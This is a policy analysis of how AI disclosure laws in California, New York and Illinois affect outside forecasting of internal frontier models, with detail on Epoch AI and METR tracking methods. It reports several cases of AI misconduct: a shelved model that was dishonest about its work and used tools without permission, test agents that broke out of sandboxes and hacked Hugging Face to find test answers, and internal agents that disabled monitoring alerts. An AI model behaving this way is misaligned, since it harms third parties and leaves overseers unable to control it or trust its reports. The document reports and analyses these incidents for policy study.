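# Do AI disclosure laws give outside forecasters better data on internal models?

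## What public trackers of AI progress can and cannot see

AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report facts about those models to the public or to a government office. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written such rules. Lawmakers had safety in mind, but the rules are also relevant to forecasting the pace of AI progress from outside the companies.

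A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company trains and tests it, and may have its own staff use it for work, before anyone else can use it. During that period it is an internal model, used inside the company but unavailable to outsiders. Outside forecasters, who predict AI progress without privileged access to company or government information, have to rely on public trackers, the open datasets, indices and charts that researchers compile, mostly from released models. If internal models are well ahead of released ones, these forecasters are working from old data, and how old depends on how the trackers collect it.

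### How the trackers work

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a database of AI models that goes back to 1950 and held 3,545 entries in June 2026. A model needs "reliable documentation of its existence" to be included, according to *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation. Staff look for new models in news coverage, releases from the main laboratories and results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days. The database cannot include a model that nobody outside its developer has heard of, so any trend line fitted to the data leaves out such models too.

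A central figure in the database is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some developers publish it. For the others, Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out several ways to estimate it. One uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the chips reach in practice, typically 30 to 50 per cent. OpenAI wrote that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and 30 per cent utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Another way is to count operations from the model's design. For a standard language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), times the number of training examples, times the number of passes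 over the data.

When a company reveals neither hardware nor design, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses them to estimate the new model's compute. This requires scores, so somebody must already have had access to the model. Using these estimates to study how compute relates to performance would be circular, because they already assume such a relationship, and Epoch AI tells analysts to exclude them from those studies.

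Every entry in Epoch AI's records carries a confidence label. "Confident" means that the 90 per cent interval extends a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of about 31. The largest training run in the records, Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is labelled "Speculative". The label applies to the least certain figure in an entry, which need not be compute, but if it does apply to compute here, the 90 per cent interval runs from 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP.

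The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, without using training compute. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5.5 at 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8). The same table has no training compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models from American companies, but it has one for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician is listed as "Unreleased" and has no ECI score. An unreleased model can therefore appear in the data once its developer talks about it, but an entry without a score is of little use to someone fitting a trend.

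METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures something else: the time horizon, or the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with people. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time t:

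P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses one half, where log t = a/b. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works unattended. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it publishes a result only once the model is public and it is confident in the estimate. It warns readers that they "shouldn't treat our reporting as a complete record of the most capable models". METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart 15 days after release, GPT-5.4 after 36 days and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 55, going by the release dates in Epoch AI's table. It listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a measurement. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it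 also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR sometimes tests models before release, so its staff can know more than its chart shows. The trackers are also not independent of one another. The time horizons in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* come directly from METR's analysis, so a forecaster who finds the same number in both places has only one measurement.

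### Computing power by laboratory

Outsiders can observe a company's data centres more easily than its models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published on 9 September, estimates how much computing power five American developers had for research, training and serving customers at the end of December 2025. The unit is the H100 equivalent, which is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

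| Developer | Median (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | The company's own figure for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Estimates of Google's chips and of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A leaked OpenAI memo on Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Estimates of Meta's chips and of the lab's share |
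| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates computing power from proxies such as electrical power and spending (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). It gives each uncertain input a range, draws many random combinations, and reports the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results.

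Epoch AI acknowledges in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that its inputs differ considerably in quality. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch has to assume which generations of Nvidia chips OpenAI rents, and it bases that assumption on Nvidia's sales. A separate estimate of the chip count, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, has a median of 1.64 million, close to the main result.

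The estimate for Anthropic rests on a competitor's guess, from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of power. That figure fits poorly with reported cloud spending. Anthropic's bill was about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that it had roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year or a difference in accounting could explain the mismatch.

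Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but DeepMind's share of the total could still be anywhere from 32 to 67 per cent. For Meta's lab the assumed range is 33 to 80 per cent, a choice Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI is the easiest to estimate because its parent, SpaceX, had to file with investors, but the documentation gives a median of 635,000 while the announcement gives 615,000.

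The intervals allow a rough test of whether disclosure helps. The top of the range is 1.3 times the bottom for SpaceXAI, 1.7 times for OpenAI, 2.5 times for DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta's lab. Part of the difference arises because labs inside large firms share their machines with advertising and search. But a couple of plain statements about capacity evidently narrowed the estimates considerably.

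None of this shows which models the chips were training. The figures were also more than eight months old when they were published. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 amount.

### Five facts a forecaster would want

To correct a public trend for what companies hold internally, a forecaster would want to know:

1. that an internal model exists, and since when;
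2. how capable it is relative to public models, preferably on the same tests;
3. its training compute;
4. how the company splits its compute between research and serving customers;
5. the degree of AI research automation, meaning how far the company uses AI systems to do the work of building and improving AI systems.

Training compute can mislead forecasters who don't know how a company splits its compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, because new methods for the later stages of training gave better returns on a smaller model. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, with much of it going to experiments. Someone who tracked only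 final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was scaling back. The spending figures and the best available estimate of the split both rest on press reports of OpenAI's projections. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly in half between research and customers.

Research automation could change how fast AI progresses, whereas the other facts help to show how far along a company is. A forecaster who extrapolates from released models would notice a change in pace late.

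### What a hidden lead does to a forecast

Suppose the best public time horizon doubles every D months, and public models will match today's best internal model in L months. If the public horizon is H today, it will be H × 2^(L/D) in L months. The best internal model already has that horizon, so the public figure understates the best internal horizon by a factor of 2^(L/D).

Four months is a fair value for D. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, puts the fitted doubling time at about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the full series. With D = 4, a two-month lead makes the factor 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and a six-month lead makes it 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the best public model had a horizon of eight hours, the best internal model would have a horizon of about 11 hours with a two-month lead and nearly 23 hours with a six-month lead. METR's present tasks could not reliably measure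 a 23-hour horizon, so access to the model would not be enough to determine the lead. With the slower doubling time of 188 days, a six-month lead gives a factor of just under 2.

If internal models lead public ones by a constant L months, the public trend still has the correct slope. The lead has little effect on forecasts of when customers will get a model with a given horizon, but it makes forecasts of when such a model will first exist L months late.

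Public data is more misleading when the lead of internal models over public ones changes. If the public doubling time is four months and the lead grows from two months to six over a year, public models improve eightfold (2^3) that year and internal models sixteenfold (2^4). The internal doubling time is then three months, but the public chart looks the same as it would with a constant lead.

The formula does treat an internal model as a released model that has arrived early. Real ones are messier.

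### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Journal's story, which Mint also ran as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was due out in October and was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without human help.

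The model was also worse in two ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. A single number for capability, or a single value of L, would not show this combination.

Jain also said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users, according to Reuters' account in The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. A model that fails the test for release can evidently still be acceptable for some internal purposes. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff still use GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hopes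 to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model. The work behind Astra may therefore reach customers under another name.

The accounts in Mint, The Standard and Digital Trends give forecasters little beyond the fact that the model exists. They omit when OpenAI finished training it and when employees first used it. They describe its capabilities only in general terms, with no benchmark score or time horizon. They also leave out its training compute, how OpenAI allocates its machines, and whether the model did any AI research. The information that did come out came through a newspaper and one executive.

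If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Epoch would probably have listed it within days, and METR might have measured it some weeks later. OpenAI shelved the model instead, so the trackers had no release to record. Astra was not necessarily OpenAI's best model. Mint notes that the company had paused training of its "most capable" models a week earlier, and that Astra was not among them. Many of the known security incidents with OpenAI's agents that year involved internal models that the company never meant to release.

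### Six questions for any disclosure rule

Whether a disclosure rule would have told forecasters more about a model like this one comes down to six questions.

1. What triggers the duty: training, internal use or release? A duty that begins at release would never have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra.
2. Which facts does the rule cover? A company could describe its safety procedures at length and disclose none of the five facts above.
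3. Who receives them? Public disclosure means that anyone can read the information. Under confidential reporting a public authority gets it and withholds it from the public, which may improve oversight without adding a point to any chart.
4. How soon do they arrive? At a doubling time of four months, a capability figure that comes out six months late is already behind by the same factor of 2.8 as in the example above.
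5. Who checks them? OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity came from a rival with investors to impress, and Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra came from the company that built it.
6. Can outsiders compare the facts across companies and over time? Even a figure as simple as 1.9 gigawatts is ambiguous, since it could mean the computing equipment alone or the whole facility with its cooling. OpenAI and Anthropic also account differently for the machines on which cloud partners run their models, and Epoch AI reckons that this choice alone could move its estimates by 10 to 25 per cent.

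## California's SB 53

California was the first American state to write such a law, and New York and Illinois followed its pattern. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. In 2024 he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build an emergency "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 mostly lets companies choose their own safety measures and requires them to disclose those choices.

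In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), California legislators wrote that public trust would benefit from more information about "frontier AI capabilities". But most of the law's duties concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

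### Who has to report

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and all later work on the model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so the count for a new version of an old model includes the old model's total. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would pass the threshold in about 29 days. Each of the five large American developers has the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's median estimates.

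A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

Developers don't have to publish a model's training compute, so outsiders can't always tell which models the law covers. Even for Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, the uncertainty in the compute estimate may extend well below the law's threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered.

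The law's main public duty for individual models depends on whether the company deploys the model. A company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, so a limited release to a few chosen customers would count. Use by the company's own staff does not count. Neither does giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so months of testing by an outside laboratory would not be a deployment.

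### What the public gets and what the state gets

Two of the documents that companies produce under SB 53 are public. The others go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, which then writes its own annual report.

| Document | Trigger | Contents | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Being a large frontier developer | How the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
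| Transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Public | At or before deployment |
| Internal-use summary | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | Cal OES | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Incident report | Discovering a "critical safety incident" | Date, why it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Cal OES | Within 15 days |
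| Annual incident report | Cal OES's review of incidents | Anonymized, aggregated information | Legislature and governor | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A framework must cover internal models by explaining how the company secures the weights of unreleased models and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reads this requirement as recognition that models used only by employees can also be dangerous. But a framework describes procedures for all of a developer's frontier models and need not name any of them. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular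 standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". One company could start its review when a hundred engineers have access to the model, and another when agents running on the model write most of the company's code. Both could satisfy the law, but outsiders couldn't compare the two companies by when their reviews began. Companies also don't have to announce that a review has taken place.

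A transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put all this in a system card, the longer document that companies often publish with a new model.

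The summaries of risk assessments are the most useful part for a forecaster, because a test of whether a model can break into a network also measures its capability. But each company chooses its own tests, so the results may not be comparable. The report can leave out training compute, how the company divides computing power between research and customers, and how much of its AI research is automated.

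Developers submit their confidential documents through an online portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The law requires an internal-use summary to cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk but doesn't list anything else it must contain. A company could apparently comply without naming a model, giving its benchmark scores or saying when employees began to use it, so the state may also lack much of the information that forecasters want.

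### A model from training to release

Under SB 53, a large developer that already has its framework on its website doesn't have to tell the public or the state when it starts training a new frontier model.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 April, and its employees start using it to write code. If the company considers this use extensive, it has to follow the review process in its framework, but the public still learns nothing. If the company assesses the catastrophic risk from this use, it sends Cal OES a summary on the usual schedule, which could be at the end of June.

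In May an agent running on the model escapes from a test environment. The company must report the escape to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, but only if it meets the law's definition of a critical safety incident. In June an outside laboratory evaluates the model, and this evaluation does not count as a deployment.

The company first has to tell the public that the model exists on 1 August, when it releases the model to customers and publishes a transparency report. Employees have been using the model for four months by then. If the time horizons of the best models double every four months, the best internal horizon is twice the best public one just before release. The transparency report has to include the August date but doesn't have to include the April one, so forecasters can't calculate the lead afterwards either. If the company had cancelled the model in July, it would never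 have had to publish a transparency report on it.

### Redactions and public records

Companies can redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those same concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers can therefore usually tell when a company has redacted its framework.

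Internal-use summaries have no redacted public version. Internal-use summaries, incident reports and whistleblower reports are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which people can request state documents. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The provision allowing this doesn't include internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with "a specific need to know".

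The annual report will cover critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report. It must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the law does not require it to include information from the internal-use summaries. Because the information must be anonymized and aggregated, a forecaster is unlikely to find the names of companies or models, let alone the models' capabilities. The report might give the number of incidents and perhaps the share that involved internal use. Even the number would be hard to interpret, because it could rise when models become more dangerous or when companies get better at detecting incidents.

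The attorney general will publish similar aggregated information about whistleblower reports, also from January 2027.

### The first year

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first prominent allegation of a breach. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that a company adopt a safety plan of its own choosing, follow it and be honest about it.

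OpenAI disputes the allegation. The company says a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy (Nolan, 2026). The published framework at least gave outsiders a standard to hold OpenAI to, but a breach is hard to prove if OpenAI itself finds the wording ambiguous.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold. Legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million when they amended the bill, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Employees who handle safety risks can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or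 a violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, was published by the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November 2026. Lead writer Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies disclose how they manage risk, and public bodies check their claims. Several basic choices are still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident information. The group also wants California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

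Some of the writers have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and Michael Chen at Cal OES.

The evidence SB 53 generates is about risk, and much of it goes only to the state. During this first year, some of the most specific public information about internal models came from incidents that the law apparently did not require anyone to report.

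### The intrusions of summer 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days, according to a court filing summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face concluded they were looking for the answers to it. The agents accessed five customer datasets. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers.

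A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of the following:

1. unauthorized access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

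OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but there are no known deaths or injuries and the known damage is far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories. Only the fourth covers behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone. It would apply here only if breaking out of a test environment counts as deception and a cyberattack on one company demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests probably wouldn't excuse OpenAI, since the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of the developer.

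At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois. Snow spoke before OpenAI published its detailed report on 26 August, so his answer may not be final on the fourth category.

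Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta disclosed a similar breakout. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these events triggered SB 53.

A later case looks closer to the fourth category. In October OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This happened outside a test, and the category is meant to protect monitoring. To qualify, the case would still have to involve deceptive techniques and materially increased catastrophic risk.

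None of the incidents is publicly known to have met the threshold, but the public couldn't easily find out if one had, because the report to Cal OES would be confidential.

People learned of the intrusions in other ways. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it in a blog post on 16 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI and outside investigators released more detail in August, and Anthropic and Meta made disclosures about their own models.

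California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

Bonta sued OpenAI under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his allegation that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI replies that it has cooperated with his office and published technical and independent reports, and that it is being singled out for a problem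 that every major laboratory has found.

In the complaint, Bonta claims that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market, able to handle more varied tasks and do far more without human intervention. He gives no supporting score or date in the introduction, and a plaintiff who wants to show danger has reason to emphasise the gap between internal and public models. Even so, the claim gives forecasters more information about that gap than SB 53 requires any company to publish.

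### Should the summaries stay confidential?

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of internal models. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed and instead required companies to send confidential summaries to the state, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

Their stated reason was security. Incident reports and internal-use assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. For example, an assessment of how a model might escape oversight could help someone who wants it to escape. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. If a new training method works, rivals would like to know months before the resulting model comes out.

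Another argument for confidentiality is that a company is more likely to write frankly about its failures if it doesn't expect journalists and plaintiffs to read the result. Bonta's lawsuit may strengthen this argument, since what OpenAI admitted to his office ended up in a public complaint within weeks. But OpenAI had already disclosed 27 incidents without any promise of secrecy, so the prospect of publicity evidently doesn't stop all disclosure.

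Critics reply that nobody can check confidential summaries. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The media can't help much with the internal-use summaries, which are confidential. A company writes the assessment, chooses what to put in the summary and sends the summary to an office that has no express power under the law to demand the full assessment. False statements about catastrophic risk are illegal, but the ban can't be enforced unless someone notices that a statement is false.

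SB 53 keeps descriptions of weaknesses in a company's defences confidential, along with the date employees started to use a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. The security argument for confidentiality is strong for the weaknesses but much weaker for the dates and scores. Rivals might learn something from those facts, but attackers would learn little.

### What California may change

In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened by requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would move some duties to well before release, but monitoring alone would not give the public anything to read.

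On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the ideas being considered included auditors inside the laboratories, a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover events like the Hugging Face attack, and independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The order put no new duties on AI companies.

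It did speed up two laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

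Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. They would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026), instead of letting companies assess their own internal models. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incidents, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

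The shorter deadline would help an emergency office far more than a forecaster. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 8 per cent in the 13 days saved, and a forecaster would benefit from the earlier report only if somebody published it.

Another recommendation, more useful for forecasting, would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could also limit this use out of concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their successors without human input. A compute figure would show how much effort a company puts into automation but not how well the automation works. The state would also need a common rule for what to count, since companies could differ on whether to include an experiment that an agent runs at a researcher's request. Whether the figure reaches the public or only a state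 office will depend on the bill legislators write.

Under the recommendations, the state would also license auditors and could assign them to developers, so that companies no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Licensed auditors could partly answer the objection that nobody can check the confidential summaries, but forecasters would gain only if the auditors published their findings.

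These are still proposals. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

### GPT-6.1 Astra under SB 53

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in September. The model almost certainly passed 10^26 operations, because it was the successor to OpenAI's flagship and the count includes compute used for any earlier model it builds on. OpenAI's revenue is also far above $500 million, so the law's heavier duties very likely applied.

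If OpenAI never gave customers access to the model, the company did not deploy it under SB 53 and owed no transparency report, even if outside testers used it. OpenAI's framework had to cover the model, but only as it covers all of the company's frontier models.

Cal OES may know more. If employees used GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from that use, OpenAI should have sent the state a summary, though it might not have identified the model. The model's known faults, dishonesty about its work and acting without permission, slightly resemble the fourth category of incident, but no public evidence shows that the model deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls, or that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

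If OpenAI releases a later model built on the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, it will have to publish a transparency report on that model, but the report won't have to mention Astra.

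## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315

New York and Illinois took most of their laws from California's SB 53. Both use its thresholds for training compute and revenue, and both require a company to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York adds a register of developers, a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and an office that can write further rules. Illinois also has the register and the shorter deadline, and from 2028 it will require a yearly outside audit.

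### New York's register of developers

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it.

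From then on, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office. Under the final text from the New York State Senate (2026), the statement must give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement, and it must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

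The list will help outsiders tell which companies the law covers, which they have to guess under SB 53. Registration "identifies developers but not their internal systems", as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) said of an earlier version of the act. In its statement, a company doesn't have to name any model, give its training compute or say whether employees use it. If it finishes a much better model, it doesn't have to update the statement, because the required information hasn't changed. The office may ask for more than the law specifies, but it only has to publish the list of developers.

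A forecaster could still learn something from a new name on the list, though not from an entry for OpenAI. Because the law covers a company from the start of training, a listed company that hadn't released a model above the threshold would probably have one in training or in internal use.

A missing name is harder to interpret because the RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This limit matters most for internal models. Any model on general sale will be in use in New York, but the law may not cover a model that only engineers in California use.

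### Faster reports and further rules

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. New York uses the same definition of an incident as California, so the doubts about whether the Hugging Face attack qualified also apply in New York. The shorter deadline gives the office an earlier warning but doesn't help forecasters, because the reports are exempt from public records requests.

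The office will also receive confidential internal-use summaries like California's. They are due every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, and it may share them with other government bodies. The exemption that should keep the summaries out of public records requests cites the section on frameworks instead of the one that requires the summaries, which looks like a drafting error.

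Each year from 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The office can also include anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it protects trade secrets and security. For example, if it had collected the dates, it could report the average time between a model's first internal use and its release.

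The office's power to write rules could matter more to forecasters. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The law's examples are information after an incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and copies of frameworks, none of which measures capability. But legislators wrote in their findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary to inform the public.

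On that basis, the office might require large developers to publish the date their staff first used each model, which none of the three state laws requires. Companies could object that such a rule has too little to do with catastrophic risk. They could also dispute whether the power to "consider" requirements includes the power to impose them.

### The Illinois audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires annual independent audits, which California and New York do not, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. The register and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or undergo audits until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

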